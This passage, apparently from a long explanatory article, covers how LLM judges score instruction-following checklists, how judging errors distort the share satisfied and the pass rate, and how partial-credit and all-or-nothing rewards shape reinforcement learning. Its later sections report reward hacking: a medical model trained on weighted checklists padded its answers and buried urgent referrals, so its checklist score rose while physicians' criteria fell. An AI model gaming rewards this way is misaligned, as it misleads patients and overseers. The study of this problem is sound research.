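| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One requirement per call, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One requirement per call, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

With reasoning, checking requirements in separate calls raised balanced accuracy by 12 points for GPT-4.1 and by 7 to 8 points for Qwen. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to overlook some requirements when it has to check many in one pass.

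However, the way the easy set was built exaggerates the difference. It consists of requirements that the judges disagreed on when they saw the whole checklist but agreed on when they saw each one alone. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so every easy label is a verdict it gave in a separate call. When it repeated nearly the same task for the comparison, it scored 95.7% on the easy cases, against 79.8% with the whole checklist. On the hard cases, separate calls improved scores by only about four points for GPT-4.1 and five for Qwen.

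In another of their experiments, which doesn't depend on these labels, three judges scored the same answers from one small model to CFBench requests. When the judges assessed the whole checklist in one call without reasoning, the share satisfied ranged from 55% according to GPT-5.1 to 80% according to GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Even then, anyone comparing two models scored by different judges could mistake a 12-point difference between judges for a difference between models.

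*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) made separate calls the default in its evaluation software so that judging one requirement would not influence the verdict on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) then tested that choice on nine human-labelled datasets, using three late-2026 judges from their makers' cheaper ranges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Judging the whole checklist in one call was more accurate in 13 of the 27 comparisons, separate calls were more accurate in 11, and three were exact ties. Only two differences were clearly more than chance under the paper's main test, and both were gains of about six points for the whole checklist on essays by language learners.

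Most of that data uses graded scales, but two of the sets have yes/no requirements. On those two, the method never changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The checklists had at most eight yes/no items, but those behind *RUBRICEVAL* were also short, averaging about five. The newer judges all reasoned by default, which may matter more than checklist length.

There is little evidence that current judges score short checklists more accurately when each item gets a separate call. The evidence is stronger for long lists and long answers, since Peng and colleagues found that judging several requirements together reduced accuracy on their long documents. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. An evaluator with a few hundred human verdicts can try both methods and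 keep the better one.

### Ranking several answers

Evaluators often need to pick the best of several answers, and a judge can do this by comparing the share of requirements each answer meets. IF-RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues, tests how well judges do this with 842 requests and 6,011 answers. The answers to each request come from the same model, so they tend to differ in which requirements they meet rather than in style. People judged whether the answers met the requirements that a program could not check.

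The main measure is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts every pair of answers in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, reached 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people who had not helped build the benchmark. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.395. Judges ranked answers better when they worked through a checklist than when they compared whole answers in pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.572 with the checklist and 0.513 without it.

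Judges were much better at recognising met requirements than unmet ones. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.909 on met requirements and 0.681 on unmet ones. The first score is less impressive than it looks because the answers met about 75% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would score about 0.85 on the met ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.845 on met requirements and only 0.335 on unmet ones, so its verdicts were hardly more useful than marking every requirement as met.

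Judges also performed worse as requests included more constraints and as the answers came from stronger models. A judge that worked well on older models may therefore do worse on newer ones, whose mistakes are fewer and harder to see.

Training can bring a weak judge up to the level of a good general one. For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues had experts go through checklists and explain each verdict. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these judgements on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding each verdict that matched the expert's. The model's F1 score against new expert verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training. The published AdvancedIF leaderboard uses o3-mini as its judge and all-or-nothing scoring, the combination most sensitive to wrong verdicts.

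### How errors change the share satisfied

Two probabilities describe a judge's errors:

- a is the chance that it accepts a requirement the answer has met.
- b is the chance that it accepts a requirement the answer has not met.

A perfect judge has a = 1 and b = 0. A strict judge has a low b but also a lower a, and a lenient judge has a high a but also a higher b. Rao and Callison-Burch's results give both values for three late-2026 judges, on physicians' verdicts about HealthBench answers and on teaching assistants' marks for university chemistry answers:

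| Judge | a, HealthBench | b, HealthBench | a, chemistry | b, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

Judging these requirements takes expert knowledge, so judges should be more accurate on a request for ten hotel reviews. The table also shows that a judge's strictness can vary by task. Luna was the strictest of the three judges on HealthBench but one of the two more lenient on chemistry.

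If p is the true share satisfied, the judge accepts a fraction a of the met requirements and a fraction b of the unmet ones:

measured share = pa + (1 − p)b

Unmet requirements marked as met and met requirements marked as unmet partly cancel in the overall score. Physicians considered 53.7% of the HealthBench requirements met, and Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 53.9% as met, although a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. Let p be the share of requirements really met, and let a and b be the shares of met and unmet requirements that the judge marks as met. The errors cancel completely only when p equals b / (1 − a + b), which is about 54% for this judge. For a model that really met 90% of the requirements, a judge with the same a and b would report 75%.

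Under this formula, errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If two models are truly 10 points apart, the measured gap is 10 × (a − b), or about 6 points here. The models stay in the same order as long as a is greater than b and both are the same for every model.

In practice, a and b can vary from model to model. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score the same research reports from three AI systems, using the same weighted checklists:

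| System | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

OpenAI's system is much closer to Grok in the first column and much closer to Gemini in the second. If each judge had fixed values of a and b, the gaps between systems would be in roughly the same proportion in both columns, so at least one judge was probably more lenient towards some systems than others. The order didn't change, but it could have if the scores had been closer.

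### How errors change the pass rate

The product rule for models' failures also applies to a judge's errors. If a judge marks each requirement correctly with probability a and its errors are independent, a perfect answer with m requirements passes all-or-nothing scoring with probability aᵐ. With a = 0.97 and 20 requirements, only 54% of perfect answers pass.

An answer that fails one requirement passes with probability b × aᵐ⁻¹. With b = 0.10, that is 5.6%. In general, an answer with u unmet requirements passes with probability:

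aᵐ⁻ᵘ × bᵘ

Two hypothetical models, each answering requests with 20 requirements, can show which score judging errors distort more. The strong model answers 60% of requests perfectly and misses one requirement in each of the others. The weak model misses ten requirements in every request. The strict judge passes 95% of met requirements (a = 0.95) and 2% of missed ones (b = 0.02), while the lenient judge passes 99.5% of met requirements (a = 0.995) and 40% of missed ones (b = 0.40).

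| | Strong model, share satisfied | Strong model, pass rate | Weak model, share satisfied | Weak model, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 98% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Strict judge | 93% | 22% | 49% | 0% |
| Lenient judge | 98% | 69% | 70% | 0% |

An overly strict judge distorts a strong model's pass rate most, because each extra requirement is another chance to fail a perfect answer. It lowers the strong model's share of requirements satisfied by 5 points and its pass rate by 38 points. An overly lenient judge has its largest effect on a weak model's share satisfied, which rises because each unmet requirement may get undeserved credit. The weak model's pass rate barely changes, since the judge would have to make ten mistakes on the same answer to pass it.

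Leniency raises the pass rate when answers miss only one requirement. About a fifth of the strong model's answers that the lenient judge passes are incomplete. This kind of error matters more as models improve and more of their failures are near misses.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the lenient judge can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model answers 60% of requests perfectly and misses ten requirements in each of the others, while another answers 50% perfectly and misses only one in each of the others. The true pass rates are 60% and 50%, but the lenient judge would report 54% and 63%, even though it treats both models the same way. Ranking the models by the share of requirements satisfied cannot reverse their order like this unless a or b differs between them.

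### When a judge's errors coincide

When a judge's mistakes cluster in the same answers, the pass rate changes but the average share of requirements satisfied does not, as with models' own failures. Clustering does, however, make the score of any one answer less reliable. With a = 0.97 and 20 requirements, the chance that a perfect answer passes could range from 40%, if the judge never makes two mistakes on the same answer, to 97%, if it always judges either all 20 requirements correctly or all 20 wrongly.

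When an answer omits a part of the request, clustered errors make a wrongful pass more likely, because one misunderstanding can affect every question about that part. In the hotel-review request, answer A has no summary and fails three of the eight questions. A judge with a = 0.97, b = 0.10 and independent errors would pass it less than once in 1,000 times, compared with about 8% of the time for answer B, which fails only one question. But if answer A ended with a two-sentence closing remark, a judge that mistook this for the summary might mark all three questions as passed, and the chance of a wrongful pass could then be as high as 10%.

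A badly worded question affects all answers similarly. If the judge always misreads one of 20 requirements and rejects it, no model can score above 95% on that request with partial credit, and none can pass it under all-or-nothing scoring.

Asking several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the errors differ between verdicts. With three independent verdicts and a = 0.97, the majority would accept a met requirement 99.7% of the time, so 95% of perfect answers with 20 requirements would pass, up from 54% with one verdict. Real gains are smaller. In Wen and colleagues' test, five votes raised the ranking correlation of GLM-4.6, an open model, from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes added nothing.

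Different judges can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident mistakes of the Decider, a classifier from Perplexity that returns probabilities without written reasons. On HealthBench, the three LLM judges repeated 44% of these mistakes, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were independent. Across all the study's data, no panel of judges did significantly better than its most accurate member.

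### Correcting and reporting the errors

If people label a sample of the judge's verdicts, the evaluator can estimate a and b and solve the earlier formula for the true share:

corrected share = (measured share − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, together with a confidence interval. For the strong model and the strict judge above, it gives (0.931 − 0.02) / 0.93, which recovers the true 98%.

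The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by a − b. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. The difference equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with 94.7% balanced accuracy magnifies errors in the measured share by a factor of about 1.1. At the accuracy given above for GPT-4o on the hard set of *RUBRICEVAL*, the factor would be more than 8, which would make the corrected score almost useless.

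Using one set of human labels to correct the scores of several models assumes that a and b are the same for all of them. The research-report scores give reason to doubt this, so it is safer to label some answers from each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes PPI++, a method that always uses labelled answers from the model under evaluation.

The pass rate is harder to correct, because raising an estimate of a to the power of 20 magnifies any error in the estimate. Suppose human labelers marked 300 requirements as met, and the judge accepted 97% of them. The true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 99%, and the chance that a perfect answer passes anywhere from 36% to 82%.

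A better approach is to have people check whole answers. The evaluator can then estimate how often the judge passes a complete answer (A) and an incomplete one (B), without assuming that errors are independent:

corrected pass rate = (measured pass rate − B) / (A − B)

But B depends on how the answers fail. The lenient judge passes 36% of the strong model's incomplete answers and almost none of the weak model's. Correcting the strong model's score with a B measured on the weak model would give 76% instead of 60%. Correcting the pass rate therefore requires a separate sample of human-checked answers for each model, preferably with many near misses.

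Correcting every wrong verdict would still leave errors in the checklist itself. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judges choosing the better of two answers were 27 points more accurate with checklists written by experts than with checklists generated by models. The experts also included requirements that the user had only implied, so the gap may be smaller for compound requests in which the user states every requirement.

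An evaluator who cannot afford human labels can still test how much the verdicts depend on the judge's strictness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how many verdicts stay the same when the judge follows a conservative, a neutral and a permissive rule. Recalculating both scores under each rule would give a range for each score to publish next to the main result. If the range were wide for the pass rate but narrow for the share of requirements satisfied, that would mean which answers pass depends on a few borderline requirements, and a person should check the verdicts on those first.

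## What happens when a model is trained on each kind of score?

In reinforcement learning from checklist scores, a model writes several answers to a request, a judge checks each answer against the checklist, and a formula turns the verdicts into a numerical reward. The training program then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of requests, the model learns whatever earns reward, whether or not the developer intended it. An all-or-nothing reward often gives the model nothing to learn from. Partial credit nearly always gives it something, but can teach it to make up for a serious failure with easy successes.

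### Sparse and dense rewards

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same request. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) gives the formula. If the answers in a group earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the training signal for answer i is its advantage:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

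When passes are rare, an all-or-nothing reward wastes most groups because every answer in them fails. If 1% of answers pass, a group of eight contains a pass only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). By the product rule, a model that meets each of 20 requirements 80% of the time has a pass rate of about 1%. Researchers call a reward that is earned this rarely sparse. At a pass rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both a pass and a failure.

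Suppose a model writes eight answers to the hotel-review request. One is perfect, four are like B (one review too long), and three are like A (no summary).

| Answer | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (1) | 1 | +2.6 | 100% | +1.5 |
| Like B (4) | 0 | −0.4 | 87.5% | +0.6 |
| Like A (3) | 0 | −0.4 | 62.5% | −1.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward strongly favours the perfect answer and gives all the others the same score. Partial credit gives A and B different scores, but it also makes the model more likely to produce answers like B, even though they break a condition.

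*MDP-GRPO* (2026) shows that passes quickly become rare as constraints are added. Before training, its model passed fewer than 10% of prompts with four constraints. On prompts with five, the pass rate reached about 12% after training with ordinary GRPO and about 20% with a version designed to preserve the learning signal.

Partial credit is dense, but it can be ambiguous, because two answers that meet different halves of a checklist earn the same reward. *Rubrics to Tokens* therefore trains a second model to predict which words in an answer affect each requirement, and directs the reward to those words. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) instead rewrites the request, deleting the requirements that the answer failed. Without the request for a summary, answer A becomes perfect. The model can then learn from it how to write the reviews, but not to include a summary.

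### Training on partial credit

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, which learns from pairs of answers instead of groups. The researchers took 130,000 requests from real conversations and had a large model write a checklist for each, with a weight for every item. The training data came from four steps:

1. The model in training writes two answers to each request.
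2. A judge scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the system averages 25 such scores. Where a program can check the item, its result is averaged in as well.
3. The system keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.
4. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one, and training makes the model favour it over the other.

The researchers also trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on overall ratings from the same judge without a checklist:

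| Benchmark score | Before training | Trained on overall ratings | Trained on checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFOBENCH, share satisfied | 78.1% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| FollowBench, share satisfied | 82.6% | 81.5% | 84.4% |
| FollowBench, pass rate | 71.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| IFEval, strict pass rate | 72.5% | 68.9% | 72.6% |

Partial-credit training therefore also raised the FollowBench pass rate, but it barely changed the strict pass rate on IFEval. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the researchers report that of the methods they tried, only checklist feedback helped on all five benchmarks. The experiment supports using checklists rather than overall ratings, but it didn't include an all-or-nothing reward.

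Mehta and colleagues trained on longer checklists, using about 900 professional tasks with 10 to 40 items each. The reward was the share of items satisfied, as judged by GPT-5-mini. They argue that an answer meeting 28 of 30 requirements should earn more than one meeting 15, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would score both the same. On tasks kept out of training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, went from meeting 57.9% of requirements to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training.

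The small model also improved on two benchmarks by other teams. Its pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, and its score on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. The largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation (23.6% to 45.7%), although every training task was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task require keeping track of many requirements at once. They caution that all these figures come from one training run, so another run might produce larger or smaller gains.

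### When all-or-nothing rewards work better

Unlike those two studies, He et al. compared the two rewards directly. They trained Llama 4 Maverick with an all-or-nothing reward, with the share of requirements satisfied, and with an equal mixture of the two. The model's average pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% before training to 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% with partial credit.

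The model already passed about half of its requests before training, so nearly every group contained both passes and failures, and sparse rewards were hardly a problem. The test also used all-or-nothing scoring, the same scoring as the winning reward. He and colleagues report an average of 55.7% for the mixed reward, but the three category scores beside it average only 52.8%, so the mixed reward may have done worst of all.

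There is also a theoretical reason why partial credit can slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how probability moves between possible answers during training. In the simplest case of their theory, the push towards an answer is:

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

A common, mediocre answer can therefore gain more probability than a rare, perfect one. Suppose a model writes answers like B 50% of the time, answers like A 49% of the time and perfect answers 1% of the time. Under partial credit, training pushes the model towards B about 25 times as strongly as towards the perfect answer. As B's share grows, the average reward approaches 87.5%, which leaves little to gain from further improvement. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. Giving B no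 credit would avoid this.

But the theory assumes that training uses the exact effect of every possible answer, including those never sampled. Real training uses only sampled answers, and at a pass rate of 1%, most groups of eight answers contain no perfect one. Partial credit can therefore be necessary early in training, even if it becomes an obstacle later.

*Planner-R1* (2025) deals with this by changing the reward during training. Its planning agents first earn credit for each constraint they meet, then for completing whole categories of constraints, and finally only for a full pass. *ScopeIF* (2026) keeps one reward throughout but adds credit for near misses:

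reward = (number of requirements met + average closeness on the unmet ones) / number of requirements

Closeness is always below 1, so all the near misses in an answer together earn less than fully meeting one more requirement. If B's long review had a closeness of 0.9, B would earn 7.9/8, or about 99%. Answer A meets five requirements, so it could never reach 6/8. However, an answer can still make up for failing one requirement by meeting another.

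### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how harmful that replacement can be. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical requests, each with a checklist of mostly 20 to 30 items, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. They then tested the model on HealthBench with two sets of criteria, neither of which was used in training. The first was the checklist written for each conversation, which resembles what the training rewarded. The second was a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

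After training, the checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers for both scores, which are averages over three training runs. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

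The researchers attribute the fall to compensation. If pᵢ is the chance that the model meets requirement i, and every weight is positive, the expected reward under a weighted sum is Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ. Its derivative, the rate at which the reward rises as pᵢ rises, is:

∂E[reward]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ / (sum of all weights)

When partial-credit scoring weights all requirements equally, meeting a requirement adds the same amount to the score however hard it is and whatever else the answer gets wrong. A correct decision to send a patient to hospital may add no more than a reminder to drink water. The model can produce the reminder easily, so it tends to learn that first.

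The researchers also measured these incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so that drop was hardly distinguishable from noise.

#### Was compensation really the cause?

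Long answers don't seem to explain the drop in the score on the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter, but the score was still only 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical items didn't help either (25.3). Penalizing drift from the original model restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall, since GPT-5.6 Luna also rated the trained model far below the untrained one. The source of the training data doesn't explain it either, since the model's score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained it to imitate good answers from the same collection, without a reward. This control is less exact than the others because it changed both the answers the model learned from and the training method.

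Changing only how the verdicts were combined did help:

| Reward used in training | Checklist score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one item on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same items, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

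Grouping the items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. But adding a single item without any grouping recovered 8.2 points (third row of the table). That item covered whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. The researchers leave it out of their method because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria, but its effect suggests that the original checklists were incomplete as well as badly combined.

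*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already attributed a similar result to incomplete checklists. In one medical experiment, judges with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can gain from padding only if the checklist rewards the padding and has no item that penalises the padded answer.

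### ProRubric

ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, has a model sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medicine, a group might cover recognising an emergency or explaining the possible causes. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every requirement in it:

reward = Σₖ Wₖ × (product of the verdicts in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of the items in group k, ignoring minus signs. For an item that describes a fault, the verdict is 1 if the answer avoids the fault. If the requirements are independent, the derivative becomes:

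∂E[reward]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / sum of all group weights) × (product of the other chances in group k)

For example, a group of three requirements might carry 3/8 of the total weight, with the model recognising the emergency 20% of the time and meeting each of the two easier requirements 90% of the time. If the three are scored separately with equal weights, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 1.25 points to the expected reward. If they are scored as an all-or-nothing group, the same improvement adds about 3 points for recognising the emergency but only 0.7 for either of the easier requirements. The model therefore gains most by improving on the requirement it meets least often.

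Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For example, ProRubric sorted a 32-item checklist for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency earns no credit if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. Failure clauses can also cover faults that no original item mentions, such as recommending a needless high-risk test. In the editing experiment, adding such a recommendation raised the reward by 0.3 points under the plain sum and lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

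In practice, the judge reads a rewritten description of each group and gives it one verdict, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. Part of ProRubric's effect may therefore come from the rewriting. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, a modest drop given how much scores vary between training runs.

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both scores, but its 36.8 was far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so the model can gain credit by adding material. Its answers were more than three times as long as before training. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

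All-or-nothing credit within each group was also not essential. A version that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale scored 36.3, about the same as ProRubric. Another version put the whole checklist in a single group and scored 36.9, but in about two thirds of its sampled sets of answers, every answer received the same reward. Its checklist score was lower than ProRubric's (33.5 against 35.0), which fits the expected drawback of a sparse reward.

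The harm also depends on the task. On a separate test of whether answers were focused and suited the user, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't fully explain the improvement.

### Equal weights can pay unequally

A model can also learn the wrong priorities because the judge recognises some requirements more clearly than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the reward gain of requirement k as:

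Δₖ = average score when the requirement is met − average score when it is not

If K requirements have equal weight, meeting requirement k raises the expected reward by Δₖ/K rather than 1/K. For yes/no verdicts, Δₖ equals a − b from the previous section, the judge's chance of accepting a met requirement minus its chance of accepting an unmet one. Suppose Δₖ is 0.98 for the "CUSTOMER" labels and 0.49 for whether the summary captures the key points. Getting the labels right would then raise the expected reward twice as much as capturing the key points, although the evaluator gave both requirements the same weight.

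Correcting the scores so that every requirement has the same gain can make the judge's rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this with the true labels, using scores that reflected how confident the judge was. On PointRubric, a labelled dataset, the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a requirement with a small gain also magnifies the random error in its scores.

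Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, their method finds the centre of the low scores and the centre of the high scores, then moves any score outside that range to the nearer centre. This raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2%. They then used the raw and limited scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, on writing tasks. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training. Averaged over three training runs, it scored 45.8 when trained with the raw scores and 52.2 with the limited ones.

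This solves a different problem from ProRubric. Fan and colleagues define the best answer as the one that meets the most requirements, so they aim to measure the sum accurately. A more accurate sum won't help if a reminder to drink water shouldn't make up for a missing referral to hospital.

### What carries over to evaluation?

The argument for dense rewards in training mostly doesn't apply to evaluation. A model can learn little in training from a 1% pass rate, but that rate is useful to someone who wants to know how often the model completes the whole task. A training step is wasted when the answers being compared all get the same score, but in an evaluation, equal scores may correctly show that two answers both failed.

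A scoring method that judges answers more accurately can still be worse to train on. On one test of choosing the better of two answers, a specialised scoring model was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist method from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. But training on the specialised model's scores lowered the FollowBench pass rate from 71.4% to 69.5%, while training on checklists raised it.

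Compensation is a concern for evaluation mainly when developers have trained the model on similar checklists. The share of items it satisfies may then rise because it has learned what checklists tend to reward. The pass rate wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because an answer can meet every item and still bury the important advice. The medical study detected the fall by using criteria that weren't used in training, and judges who saw no checklist provided a further check.

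The medical result may also overstate the danger for ordinary compound requests. Much of the padding was advice the user hadn't asked for. If a checklist contains only what the user requested, a model has fewer ways to earn credit with unwanted material. It could still learn to perfect the labels and neglect the summary, but none of these studies measured how training affects how often models leave out whole sub-requests.

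ProRubric's formula can also give odd results when used for evaluation. Suppose the five questions about the hotel reviews form one group and the three about the summary form another. Answer A, which has no summary, gets full credit for the reviews group and scores 62.5%. Answer B includes both the reviews and the summary, but it scores only 37.5% because one review is too long and it gets no credit for that group.
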